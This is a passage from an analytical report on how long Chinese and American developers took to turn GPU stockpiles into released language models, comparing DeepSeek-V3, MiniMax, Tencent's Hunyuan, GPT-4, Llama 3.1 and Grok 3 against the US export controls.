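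The 10,000 H100s are the most contentious part. Nvidia could never legally sell that chip to China, and The Decoder reported that US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding some. H100s inside China would suggest smuggling, but a foreign subsidiary could have legally bought them for use abroad until October 2023, when the rule began to cover companies with a Chinese parent. SemiAnalysis describes DeepSeek's chips as somewhat spread out geographically, which would fit either explanation.

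Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek had deliberately left the compute for R1 out of its first paper, because the figure would have shown that it had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek published the figure later in 2025, in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. It was only 147,000 GPU-hours, which a few hundred chips could supply. This weakens the argument but doesn't settle the matter, since the figure comes from DeepSeek and leaves out the trials on A100s and any failed runs.

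### What would change with a larger stock

The bounds on V3's conversion time depend on the type of chip and when it arrived, so they are the same whether DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s or 10,000. Training takes up a small share of that time in either case. If DeepSeek had secretly used 10,000 H800s for V3, the same number of GPU-hours would have taken under 12 days, or less than 3% of the shortest conversion time.

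A larger stock makes it harder to blame the delay on a lack of chips. Over 430 days, 10,000 H800s could have provided enough GPU-hours for 37 runs the size of V3's, compared with fewer than eight on 2,048 H800s. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek had a lot of computing power for experiments and still took more than a year to reach V3. If it had only 2,048, some experiments may have been delayed, and more chips might have brought V3 forward by weeks or months.

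The timing would be wrong only if DeepSeek used chips from a different source, such as H100s or smuggled H800s that arrived in 2024. Evidence that DeepSeek was running H800s by January 2024 and Nvidia's statement about the R1 chips both make this less likely, but neither covers the whole V3 cluster.

How many chips DeepSeek had matters much more for claims about efficiency. V3's final training run was cheap whatever else DeepSeek owned, but the broader claim that a company could reach the frontier with only about 2,000 good chips holds only if DeepSeek had no large hidden stock. That claim also leaves out the A100s.

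Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, regarded chips as his main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him, in a 2024 translation, as saying that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang has good reason to criticise the export rules, but his complaint is compatible with how V3 was developed. DeepSeek's H800s had enough capacity to train V3 well before the company was ready to start, but with more of them it could have tested more ideas at once and then trained a larger model.

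## What the other Chinese buyers trained, and when

DeepSeek needed at least 14 months to turn its H800s into V3, if it acquired all the chips before export controls covered them. Other Chinese developers released models within a year of a new chip's launch, but those models used a small fraction of V3's training compute. Most of the good evidence comes from developers with 500 to 2,500 chips. The four largest buyers had far more chips but published much less about their hardware.

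### Models with known hardware

The table lists models whose developers named the chips they used, with V3 for comparison. Training compute comes from the formula given earlier, except for Hunyuan-Large's, which is a rough estimate explained below. As before, the conversion times are bounds based on when the chip was launched and banned. If a model came out before or just after the ban, the lower bound is the estimated length of the training run, or the time since the developer got access to the cluster.

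| Model | Developer | Release | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Shortest conversion time | Longest conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 768 A100s | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3 months | More than 2 years |
| Baichuan 2 (larger version) | Baichuan | September 2023 | 1,024 A800s | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2 weeks | 10 months |
| Skywork-13B | Kunlun | October 2023 | 512 A800s | 2.5 × 10²³ | 39 days | 12 months |
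| Hunyuan-Large | Tencent | November 2024 | H20s, number unknown | Roughly 2 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Under 13 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14 months | 21 months |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 1,500 to 2,500 H800s | 2.8 × 10²³ per trillion tokens | 15 months | 22 months |

Training Baichuan 2 took about a sixteenth of V3's compute and about a hundredth of GPT-4's, which outside estimates put at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before Baichuan 2 came out.

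### A hundred days with A100s

GLM-130B is the only model in the table with a known date on which its developers got their chips. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up Zhipu AI released it just before the export controls began. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the project's dates in *GLM-130B*. On 26 April 2022, Zhipu gave the team access to 96 servers, each with eight A100s. After a week of tests, the team trained the model for 58 days, from 6 May to 3 July, and presented it in a blog post on 4 August, 100 days after getting access to the chips.

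The team had done most of the preparation earlier, on other machines. It first tried to train the model in January 2022 on a few donated GPUs, and found the work much harder than expected. Servers failed at random, the program used too much memory, and training could not resume properly from a checkpoint. More than 30 trial runs at the full model size failed. One ran for a week before the team found that different parts of the cluster had loaded the training text in different orders, so the model's inputs did not match the correct answers. The team also adapted its code to several other kinds of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910.

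The project took about seven months from the first attempt. A developer that can test its software elsewhere before its main chips arrive will therefore have a short conversion time, even if the whole project is long. Zhipu may also have owned the A100s well before it lent them to the team, so the 100 days are a better measure of the team's time with the chips than of Zhipu's.

The run was inefficient by later standards, with utilisation of 32.5%. At that rate, training on the model's 400 billion tokens would have taken the cluster about 46 days without interruptions. The frequent hardware failures that Zeng and colleagues mention probably accounted for the other 12 days.

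### Small models within a year

Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, released Baichuan 2 ten months after Nvidia launched the A800. It trained two versions, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on 2.6 trillion tokens each. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company's 1,024 A800s each achieved more than 180 teraFLOPS, or about 58% of their peak. At that speed, the larger model would have taken less than 13 days to train, and both together about 20. The actual runs probably took longer, since Baichuan's teams shared the chips and its software added or removed servers as availability changed.

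The internet company Kunlun had half as many A800s, 512, and trained Skywork-13B on them in 39 days. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) puts utilisation at 56.5% and throughput at 1,873 tokens per second per chip, which is consistent with processing 3.2 trillion tokens in that time. Kunlun had planned to stop at 2 trillion but continued because the model was still improving. The newest text in its collection dates from 30 June 2023, about four months before the model's release.

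Both companies were using their A800s while Nvidia could still legally sell them the chip, so smuggling is very unlikely to distort these two cases.

They could move quickly because they built mostly on published designs. Kunlun adopted the main features of LLaMA, Meta's public model family, after comparing it with an older design in two small test runs. It based its training software on Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Baichuan trained a series of models with up to 3 billion parameters and used the results to accurately predict how well its full-size models would learn. Even the largest of these trials would have needed only about a day on the whole cluster. The GLM team's final run a year earlier had used about as much compute as these companies' full-size runs, but the team had spent months working out how to keep such a run stable.

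Cluster size also limited what these companies could attempt. A run with V3's compute would have taken Baichuan's 1,024 A800s about seven months and Kunlun's 512 about fourteen. Baichuan would have needed more than three years to match GPT-4's estimated compute. Larger projects on A800s would probably still have been under way when these two models appeared.

Test scores can make these models look closer to the frontier than their training compute suggests. The larger Baichuan 2 model scored 58% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. But it solved 17% of a common set of programming problems, while GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 52% and GPT-4 solved 70%.

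A developer can also raise exam scores with very little extra training. Wei and colleagues took an early version of Skywork-13B and trained it on another billion tokens of text resembling exam questions, which would take their cluster about 17 minutes. Its score rose from 28% to 51% on C-Eval and from 7% to 41% on a set of school mathematics problems, but it became worse at predicting ordinary text. They also found that Baichuan 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-14B predicted the published practice problems for that mathematics test much better than the test problems. This suggests that both developers had trained on the practice problems. Doing so makes a high score weaker evidence of general ability, though it is not the same as training on the test.

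### 01.AI's stock and its two models

Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023, and the company released a somewhat larger model, Yi-34B, that November. Any chips it bought for itself must have arrived in the ten months or so before the release. If it bought them early in the year, it took roughly eight to ten months to train and release a model with them.

According to *Yi* (2024), 01.AI trained its 34-billion-parameter model on 3.1 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times as much as the larger Baichuan 2 model but less than a fifth as much as V3. A cluster of 1,000 A800s running at 50% utilisation could do that much computation in about 47 days.

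01.AI saved time by basing its code on LLaMA and concentrating on the training text, which it filtered heavily. It also chose a modest size so that people could run a compressed version of the model on a single consumer graphics card. The model performed about as well as GPT-3.5. DeepSeek, which had inherited a cluster from 2021, released a programming model of almost the same size that month. Owning A100s two years earlier gave DeepSeek no obvious lead over a newcomer for a model of this kind.

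The makeup of 01.AI's stock is less clear. The company wrote software that moved training jobs between several clouds and clusters, depending on which servers were free. This suggests it rented at least some of its computing power.

The 18 months that Lee expected his chips to last would have ended around the spring of 2025. 01.AI released its next flagship, Yi-Lightning, well within that period, on 16 October 2024. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) says the model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from competing models. It tied with a version of Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. If 01.AI used only chips stockpiled before the export controls, it took at least about 12 months to turn them into Yi-Lightning.

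The ranking lends some support to Lee's confidence, because 01.AI produced a much stronger model before the 18 months were over. However, Yi-Lightning did less well on standard academic tests than in the votes, which 01.AI attributed to its focus on practical use. The model was also a mixture of experts, so the chip stock may have lasted partly because 01.AI had found a way to train with less computing power.

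### MiniMax and its 2,000 or so H800s

The closest parallel to V3 is MiniMax-01, which the start-up MiniMax released within weeks of it. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and both companies used roughly 2,000 H800s. MiniMax-01 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them for each token, compared with V3's 37 billion. The company claims in *MiniMax-01* (2025) that the model matches GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests.

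Training on each trillion tokens would take about four days on 2,000 H800s at 40% utilisation. A run on 10 trillion tokens, for example, would last about 40 days and use 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As with V3, a run of that length would account for only a small part of the 15 to 22 months since the chips became available.

MiniMax did a lot of research in the meantime. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In seven of every eight layers, MiniMax instead used lightning attention, which makes the work grow only in proportion to the length. According to the company, nobody had used this kind of method in a model anywhere near as large. MiniMax tested the idea on a series of smaller models before settling on the final size. It also wrote its own training software because it found the existing free software inadequate.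 To grade the quality of its training text, it used its own earlier model, a mixture of experts with 60 billion parameters.

Like DeepSeek, MiniMax spent time on an earlier model, a new design and its own software, and the two companies released the resulting models at almost the same time. V3's long conversion time is therefore less likely to have been due to something peculiar to DeepSeek.

A weakness of this comparison is that MiniMax may have rented its H800s or shared them with other projects, since the number available to it kept changing, between 1,500 and 2,500. A rental could have begun long after October 2023, in which case the company's conversion time would be much shorter than 15 months.

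MiniMax also tuned the finished model to run on H20s so the company could keep more of its H800s for training. The model reached more than 75% of the H20's peak speed.

### What Tencent used for Hunyuan

Tencent had one of the largest stocks of H800s in China, but it said it trained its best documented language model, Hunyuan-Large, on the weaker H20. The statement is in the README file that Tencent released with the model's parameters and training code in November 2024, according to *Whack-a-Chip*.

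The paper also tests how much the code reveals without that statement. Three clues narrow down the hardware:

- The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips.
- It uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation.
- It lets chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre products.

The A100, A800, H800 and H20 all remain possible, so the evidence for the H20 rests on the README file. Tencent had little reason to lie about a chip it could legally buy. But developers publish training code largely so that others can adapt the finished model, and the hardware they recommend for that may differ from what they used for pretraining.

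The Washington think tank IFP states in its summary that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, but later says only that Tencent "may have used" them for Hunyuan-Large. IFP focuses mainly on a US rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. It calculates that Tencent could have stayed under the limit with fewer than about 2,700 H20s, but that training would then have taken at least four months, so it infers that Tencent probably used a larger cluster. That is plausible, but a four-month run is also possible, and Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took.

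By a rough estimate based on IFP's calculation, 2,700 H20s running for four months at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ training operations, or half of V3's total.

If Tencent did train the model on H20s, it released the model less than 13 months after the first deliveries, since Nvidia designed the chip after the rule of 17 October 2023. That is shorter than even the minimum time for V3, a model of the same order of magnitude. Tencent already had a large engineering staff and older chips for trial runs, so it could have prepared much of the work before the H20s arrived.

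*Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which makes Tencent's achievement look easier than it was. By the export rules' measure of computing power, Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to match one H800. The H20 does have more memory than the usual H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), which helps when a developer has to spread a large model over many chips.

Other Tencent projects used older or more restricted chips. Tencent reported experiments on A100s for HunyuanDiT, an image generator released in May 2024. It could have bought those chips legally until August 2022 and kept using them, although *Whack-a-Chip* presents their use as a sign that Chinese companies were evading the controls. If Tencent did buy them legally, at least 20 months passed between purchase and release, which mostly reflects how long the chips remain useful. A video-game generator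 from November 2024 is harder to explain, because its developers reported using eight H100s. They had earlier presented what seems to be the same project as Tencent's, but the later paper did not mention the company, so it is unclear who owned the chips or where they were.

### Doubao, Qwen and Ernie

The best evidence for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, is indirect. ByteDance published details of a training run on more than 10,000 chips but did not name the model, so nobody outside the company can tie that run to a particular version of Doubao.

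ByteDance's cluster was powerful enough to train a leading model. At the speed of the company's largest published test, it could have completed the computation used to train V3 in about 18 days, and the estimated amount for GPT-4 in less than four months. A lack of machines for one large run therefore doesn't explain why whatever ByteDance trained in 2023 and 2024 drew less public attention than V3.

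Alibaba released its Qwen models for download, so outsiders know a good deal about their abilities, but they know much less about the chips used to train them. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that Alibaba trains on both Nvidia chips and chips from its subsidiary T-Head, but these reports do not establish which chips were used to train which Qwen models.

By October 2023, Alibaba had released Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter version on recent Chinese web text, and it did slightly worse than their own model, Skywork-13B. The exact order matters little, since they were judging their own work. But Omdia's estimate of 25,000 H800s for Alibaba in 2023 is almost 50 times the number of chips Kunlun used, so Alibaba either had not yet used most of its chips for language models or was keeping its bigger models private.

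Baidu began training very large models before the export controls. Its ERNIE 3.0 Titan had 260 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues described it in 2022 as the largest Chinese language model. GLM-130B, with half as many parameters, beat it on Chinese-language tests. Ríos and colleagues list ERNIE 3.0 Titan as trained on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips.

This is evidence about Baidu's options but not about the later models behind ERNIE Bot. Baidu also designs its own Kunlun chips, including one for training. It could therefore have trained those models on its H800s, its A800s, domestic chips or some combination, and the time from any particular delivery to a version of ERNIE is unknown.

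### Why the largest buyers did not come first

V3 and R1 were the first Chinese language models to attract wide attention abroad, although DeepSeek probably had far fewer chips than Tencent or ByteDance. A common explanation is that the big companies also needed their chips to run advertising systems, recommend videos and posts, and rent computing power to customers.

By Omdia's estimate, the cluster that trained V3 was equal to 4% of the H800s Tencent received in 2023, so other work would have left Tencent short of chips for such a run only if it took up about 96% of them. ByteDance is known to have had more than 10,000 chips available for a single training job. Other work could still have reduced the number of experiments that researchers could run, which affects when a model like V3 is finished more than the final run does. None of the four companies has published how it divided its chips,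 so the size of that effect is unknown.

Secrecy explains the lack of evidence about these companies better than it explains why they are less well known than DeepSeek. A company can hide which chips it used and what it trained for internal purposes, but people can still try its chatbot and notice that it is good. 01.AI offered Yi-Lightning through its own online platform, and the model still reached sixth place on Chatbot Arena. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large for anyone to download seven weeks before DeepSeek's V3 appeared, yet it attracted far less attention than V3.

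The difference may lie partly in the models. *Whack-a-Chip* describes Hunyuan-Large as state of the art on several tests, but only compared with models released months earlier, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2. By the rough estimate above, DeepSeek-V3 used about twice as much compute as Hunyuan-Large, and DeepSeek had already tested its main components in V2. DeepSeek's research choices therefore probably gave it an advantage that Tencent could not immediately make up with a larger stock of chips.

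Model quality doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's greater fame either. MiniMax claimed results comparable to GPT-4o at almost the same time as DeepSeek, with a similar number of chips, but remained much less known. R1 and the widely repeated $5.6 million figure also drew attention to DeepSeek. Which model foreign newspapers covered first is therefore an unreliable guide to which company first turned its chips into a leading model.

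Yi-Lightning, Hunyuan-Large, DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-01 all came out between mid-October 2024 and January 2025. Their developers ranged from start-ups to one of China's largest companies, and they didn't all use the same chips. The size of a developer's stockpile doesn't seem to have determined when it released its model, because Tencent would then have been well ahead of MiniMax.

All four models are mixtures of experts, a method that was spreading quickly among Chinese developers. For Yi-Lightning, 01.AI divided its experts into smaller units, an idea it credited to a paper that DeepSeek researchers had published earlier in 2024. MiniMax's tests found that a mixture of experts clearly outperformed an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. A company that received thousands of H800s in the summer of 2023 could have started a large run that autumn, but only with an older design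 that needed more compute to reach the same performance. Companies that waited, or that spent the year on smaller models, were able to train much better models on the same chips.

Among the models with known dates, the spread of better methods explains the timing more convincingly than the number of chips each company held. Four models are too few to prove this, and all four come from companies that chose to publish. ByteDance, Alibaba or Baidu may have trained a comparable model in early 2024 and kept it private.

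## How long American developers took with the same chip generations

If DeepSeek and MiniMax had their H800s before legal sales ended, both took more than a year to produce a leading model with them. The export controls may have caused some of that delay, but large models may take that long even without them. American developers used the same generations of chips with full-speed links and no export limits, and four of their models have dates useful for comparison: OpenAI's GPT-4, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3.

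The bounds need some adjustment for American developers, who could keep buying a chip for years. No ban sets the latest date on which a chip could have arrived, so that date has to come from statements about clusters and training runs. The launch date is also a less precise guide to when chips arrived, because many buyers received theirs long afterwards. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, H100s made up more than half of total computing performance only by July 2024, almost two years after they went on sale.

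### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months after Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, but it probably waited more than half that time for its chips. Microsoft executive Kevin Scott, quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's notes *Microsoft supercomputers*, said that in 2022 the company delivered the system that trained GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives August 2022 as the end of training. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of the period took about three months, so the chips must have been in place by early June 2022. OpenAI therefore took about 9 to 14 months to turn them into a released model.

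GPT-4 probably came out closer to 14 months after the chips arrived. In its GPT-4 announcement, reprinted by TechPowerUp (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-3.5 about a year earlier as a first test run of its new system. If that test used the new supercomputer, the chips had arrived by about March 2022, at least 12 months before GPT-4 came out.

The evidence is weakest on which type of chip OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits the hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. TechCentral describes how Microsoft connected tens of thousands of A100s for OpenAI, which makes the A100 very likely, but the article does not link those chips to GPT-4 specifically.

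About seven months of GPT-4's conversion time came after training finished. OpenAI (2023) reported spending six months making the model safer and more aligned, which included training it on more human feedback. More chips would not have shortened that stage much.

Before the chips arrived, OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing the supercomputer with Microsoft, so the conversion time leaves out a large part of the project. High-Flyer had its A100s earlier than OpenAI but was not yet trying to build a large language model.

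### Inflection-2

On 27 June 2023, Inflection AI, a start-up little more than a year old, reported in *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* that its cluster had more than 3,500 H100s and was still growing. The cluster was the fastest at the language-model task in MLPerf, an industry contest in which companies time standard training tasks.

Less than five months later, Inflection had finished training a large model on 5,000 H100s. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), published on 22 November, gives the training compute as about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's. Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Inflection-2, Claims New AI Model Outperforms Rivals* dates the end of training to the week before. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput, the run would have taken about 58 days, so it probably began in September. If the cluster reached 5,000 chips after the June announcement,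 Inflection finished the run roughly two to five months after it had enough chips.

Inflection announced the model in November without releasing it. The company still had to put it through several alignment steps before using it in Pi, its chatbot, so the full conversion time was longer. Inflection's claim to have the world's second most capable language model was based on its own tests.

Inflection had released a smaller model sooner. In a post by Nvidia, Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said that the model behind Pi was trained on H100s belonging to CoreWeave, a cloud company. Pi was available by June 2023, ten months after the US licence notice, which came before the H100 went on sale. Like the small Chinese models of 2023, Inflection's model followed a new chip within a year.

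CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nvidia helped build Inflection's cluster, and Inflection could keep adding chips to it. Epoch AI believes developers can add newly acquired chips during a training run with some engineering effort. A Chinese company limited to the chips it had stockpiled before the export controls could not do this.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published far more about Llama 3.1 405B than OpenAI did about GPT-4. It released the model on 23 July 2024, the date on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It had trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s in a cluster of about 24,000. Meta engineers wrote in @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) that they had built the cluster in 2023. The conversion time, from built cluster to released model, was therefore 7 to 19 months.

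The upper end is very unlikely, because Meta would have needed more than 16,000 H100s at the start of 2023. That November, Nvidia and Microsoft each entered MLPerf with 10,752 H100s, three times the largest number in the previous round. Companies don't enter all their clusters, but the jump suggests that clusters of this size were still new. If Meta's chips arrived in the second half of 2023, the conversion took 7 to 13 months.

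Meta had to fit the chips into data centres designed for other work. It could not change the cooling in time, according to an engineering post from June (Meta, 2024), so it kept air cooling while raising each chip's power to 700 watts. The servers needed a new mechanical design and another round of testing. To fit more servers, Meta moved supporting equipment out of the hall. Its largest earlier cluster with the same type of network had only about 4,000 chips.

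Meta (2024) reported in March that chips in its new large clusters had initially communicated at 10% to 90% of the possible speed, while small clusters had exceeded 90% from the start. Engineers brought the large clusters up to the same level by changing how the software assigned jobs to servers and routed data. They also cut the time to start some jobs from hours to minutes.

Meta was training Llama 3 on this cluster on 12 March, and when Meta (2024) released two smaller versions on 18 April, its largest models were still in training. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. If that run was under way on both 12 March and 18 April, it would have ended between mid-April and late May, two to three months before release.

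Post-training took up at least part of those last months. Meta did six rounds, each time collecting new human judgments of the model's answers and new training examples. A larger cluster could generate the examples faster, but people still had to compare the answers.

Interruptions were frequent but took up little time. During 54 days of pretraining, the job stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Only 47 stops were planned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the others, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly just three times. Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so interruptions took up at most about eight days of the 78-day run.

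Meta also avoided risky research on the model's design. It chose an ordinary model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. To choose the model's size, it trained a series of small models. The largest of these used 10²² FLOP, which the full cluster could have done in about 25 minutes.

### Colossus and Grok 3

xAI had the shortest conversion time of the four. Elon Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, online that weekend. He said the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had built the cluster to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025.

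Construction cannot have taken all 122 days, because counting back from that weekend gives early May and, by Fortune's account, xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. The figure presumably includes some planning, which fits the description "from conception to completion" in Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024). The chips therefore reached the data centre between June and the beginning of September, and the conversion took 5 to 9 months.

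In a press release reprinted by TechPowerUp, Nvidia gave a more useful figure for the time from delivery to a working cluster. It said training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. But training could have begun on part of the cluster while xAI was still installing the rest, and it may have begun with a test job instead of Grok 3. Nvidia had sold xAI the hardware and was using Colossus to advertise its networking equipment, so it had an incentive to choose the most impressive number.

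Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took about three months, or between a third and three-fifths of its conversion time. Training took 9% to 13% of V3's conversion time. xAI therefore spent much less time than DeepSeek on other work after its chips arrived.

xAI also had far more computing power. With its first 100,000 chips, Colossus could have supplied all of V3's GPU-hours in 28 hours. Pilz and colleagues estimate that by March 2025, when xAI had doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, the hardware had cost $7 billion and the cluster needed 300 megawatts of power. Few developers could have copied this approach, even without export controls.

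### Was DeepSeek slow?

The table sets the American models beside V3. The run lengths are estimates except for V3's and Llama's, which come from the developers' GPU-hours.

| Model | Chips | When the chips were in place | Release | Conversion time | Length of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A100s, probably tens of thousands | January to early June 2022 | March 2023 | 9 to 14 months | About 3 months |
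| Inflection-2 | 5,000 H100s | Probably July to September 2023 | After November 2023 | Unknown; 2 to 5 months to the end of training | About 2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 16,384 H100s | 2023, probably the second half | July 2024 | 7 to 19 months, probably under 13 | At least 78 days |
| Grok 3 | 100,000 H100s | June to early September 2024 | February 2025 | 5 to 9 months | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | March to October 2023 | December 2024 | 14 to 21 months | 57 days |

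V3 took longer than Grok 3 and probably longer than Llama 3.1 405B. Its shortest possible time is about the same as GPT-4's longest. If V3 actually took close to 14 months, as seems likely, DeepSeek needed zero to seven months longer than OpenAI or Meta. V2 took 6.5 to 13.5 months, about as long as their models, but was not as close to the frontier.

DeepSeek and Meta probably both received most of the relevant chips in the second half of 2023, so comparing their release dates is simpler and avoids the uncertainty over exact delivery dates. DeepSeek released V2 two months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 five months after it. Judging by V3, DeepSeek took roughly five months longer than Meta.

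V3's final run was shorter than Meta's even though DeepSeek had an eighth as many chips, because Llama 3.1 405B needed 11 times as many GPU-hours. DeepSeek could not have followed Meta's approach of training a very large model of a standard design with its 2,048 H800s. Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours would have taken 627 days on those chips, even if they had matched the H100's full speed. A run started on the day H800 sales ended would have finished in July 2025.

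A small stock of chips may therefore have delayed DeepSeek indirectly, by forcing it to develop a model design that needed much less computing power. But with the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated, it could have completed a training run of Llama's size in about four months. It might also have done the same research without export controls, because any developer benefits from models that are cheaper to train and run.

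The months of testing before GPT-4's release make it harder to compare with DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 within eight months of getting the chips and released it about seven months later. DeepSeek has published the length of V3's training run but not its dates, so the time between training and release is unknown. If V3 came out soon after training, DeepSeek took considerably longer than OpenAI to get from chips to a trained model, even though the total times to release were similar.

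OpenAI also knew what its supercomputer would look like and could write software for it before delivery. Nvidia launched the H800 only in March 2023, so DeepSeek had little chance to prepare for the chip's slower links before it was available. The export rules did cause this delay, though DeepSeek's papers don't contain enough information to tell how many weeks it added.

Experience also makes later models easier to build than earlier ones. GPT-4 took hundreds of people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining the later GPT-4.5, thought five to ten could now repeat the work. OpenAI's conversion time for GPT-4 therefore includes time spent on problems that a company starting in late 2023 could partly avoid by reading published research. This advantage should have made DeepSeek faster than OpenAI, so V3's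 14 months look a little slower.

The American cases, like the Chinese ones, leave out failed and unannounced projects. Most of V3's 14 months looks like the normal time needed to build a large model, and export controls could probably explain a few months of it.

### Whether conversion has become faster

Grok 3's 5 to 9 months is well below GPT-4's 9 to 14, but the gap may not mean that developers have become quicker at using new chips. xAI bought a chip that had been on sale for almost two years, by which time engineers knew its faults and had software ready for it. OpenAI also spent half a year on safety work, and the two companies' choices about testing could account for much of the gap. Grok 3 took up to 30 months counting from the H100's first sales, longer than V3 took from the H800's launch.

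A better test would be a model trained on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted about 30,000 GB200s, which are Blackwell chips, at xAI's original Colossus site by September 2025. The site also had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, so even a model known to have been trained there could have used mostly older chips. The count shows that the GB200s had arrived by September 2025, but not how long it takes to turn them into a model or whether Blackwell has made the process faster.

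## How long the old chips kept producing models

Chinese developers were still releasing strong models trained on H800s in early 2026, more than two years after Nvidia's last legal sale of the chip in China. By then they also had H20s, smuggled American chips and Huawei chips. For a leading Chinese model released after about mid-2024, the release date alone is therefore not enough to show that it was trained on chips stockpiled before the controls. Outsiders need the developer to name the chips, and DeepSeek's account of pretraining V4, its large model of April 2026, does not name them.

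### Later models trained on H800s

Three later models have stated H800 training, and the table sets them beside V3. Compute comes from the usual formula and covers pretraining only.

| Model | Developer | Release | Stated chips | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Time since H800 sales ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June 2025 | 512 H800s for reinforcement learning | 2.1 × 10²⁴, on top of MiniMax-01 | 20 months |
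| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | H800s, in multiples of 256 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 21 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Early 2026 | H800s | 2.9 × 10²⁴, on top of Kimi K2 | About 27 months |

MiniMax made M1, a reasoning model, from the language model it had released in January 2025, much as DeepSeek had made R1 from V3. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company first continued pretraining on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with more science, code and reasoning problems than before. The main stage after that was reinforcement learning, in which the model learned by trial and error on problems, as R1 had. This stage took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, 1.75 times what DeepSeek reported for R1.

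MiniMax put the rental cost of the reinforcement learning at $534,700, which works out to just over $2 per GPU-hour. Like the $5.6 million figure for V3, this covers only part of the work. At 40% utilisation, the extra pretraining would take about 1.4 million H800 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as the reinforcement learning.

Better methods kept the second stage cheap. During reinforcement learning, reasoning models spend much of the time writing very long answers. MiniMax's lightning attention lets M1 write a 100,000-token answer with only about a quarter of the operations R1 needs. MiniMax also devised a training method that matched an existing one in half the steps, though the company compared the two on a smaller model from Alibaba. In MiniMax's own tests, M1 did better overall than the original R1 but worse than an updated R1 in mathematics and programming contests.

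The start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 a month later. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 54% more than V3, but it uses fewer of them for each token (32.6 billion against 37 billion). Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a cluster of H800s. The training run took about 8% less compute than V3's.

Moonshot wrote its software to run on any multiple of 32 eight-chip servers, so the smallest possible cluster had 256 H800s. At 40% utilisation, pretraining would have taken almost a year on 256 chips and about six weeks on 2,048. Moonshot wanted this flexibility because the number of available machines often changes during training, which suggests it shared its cluster or rented part of it.

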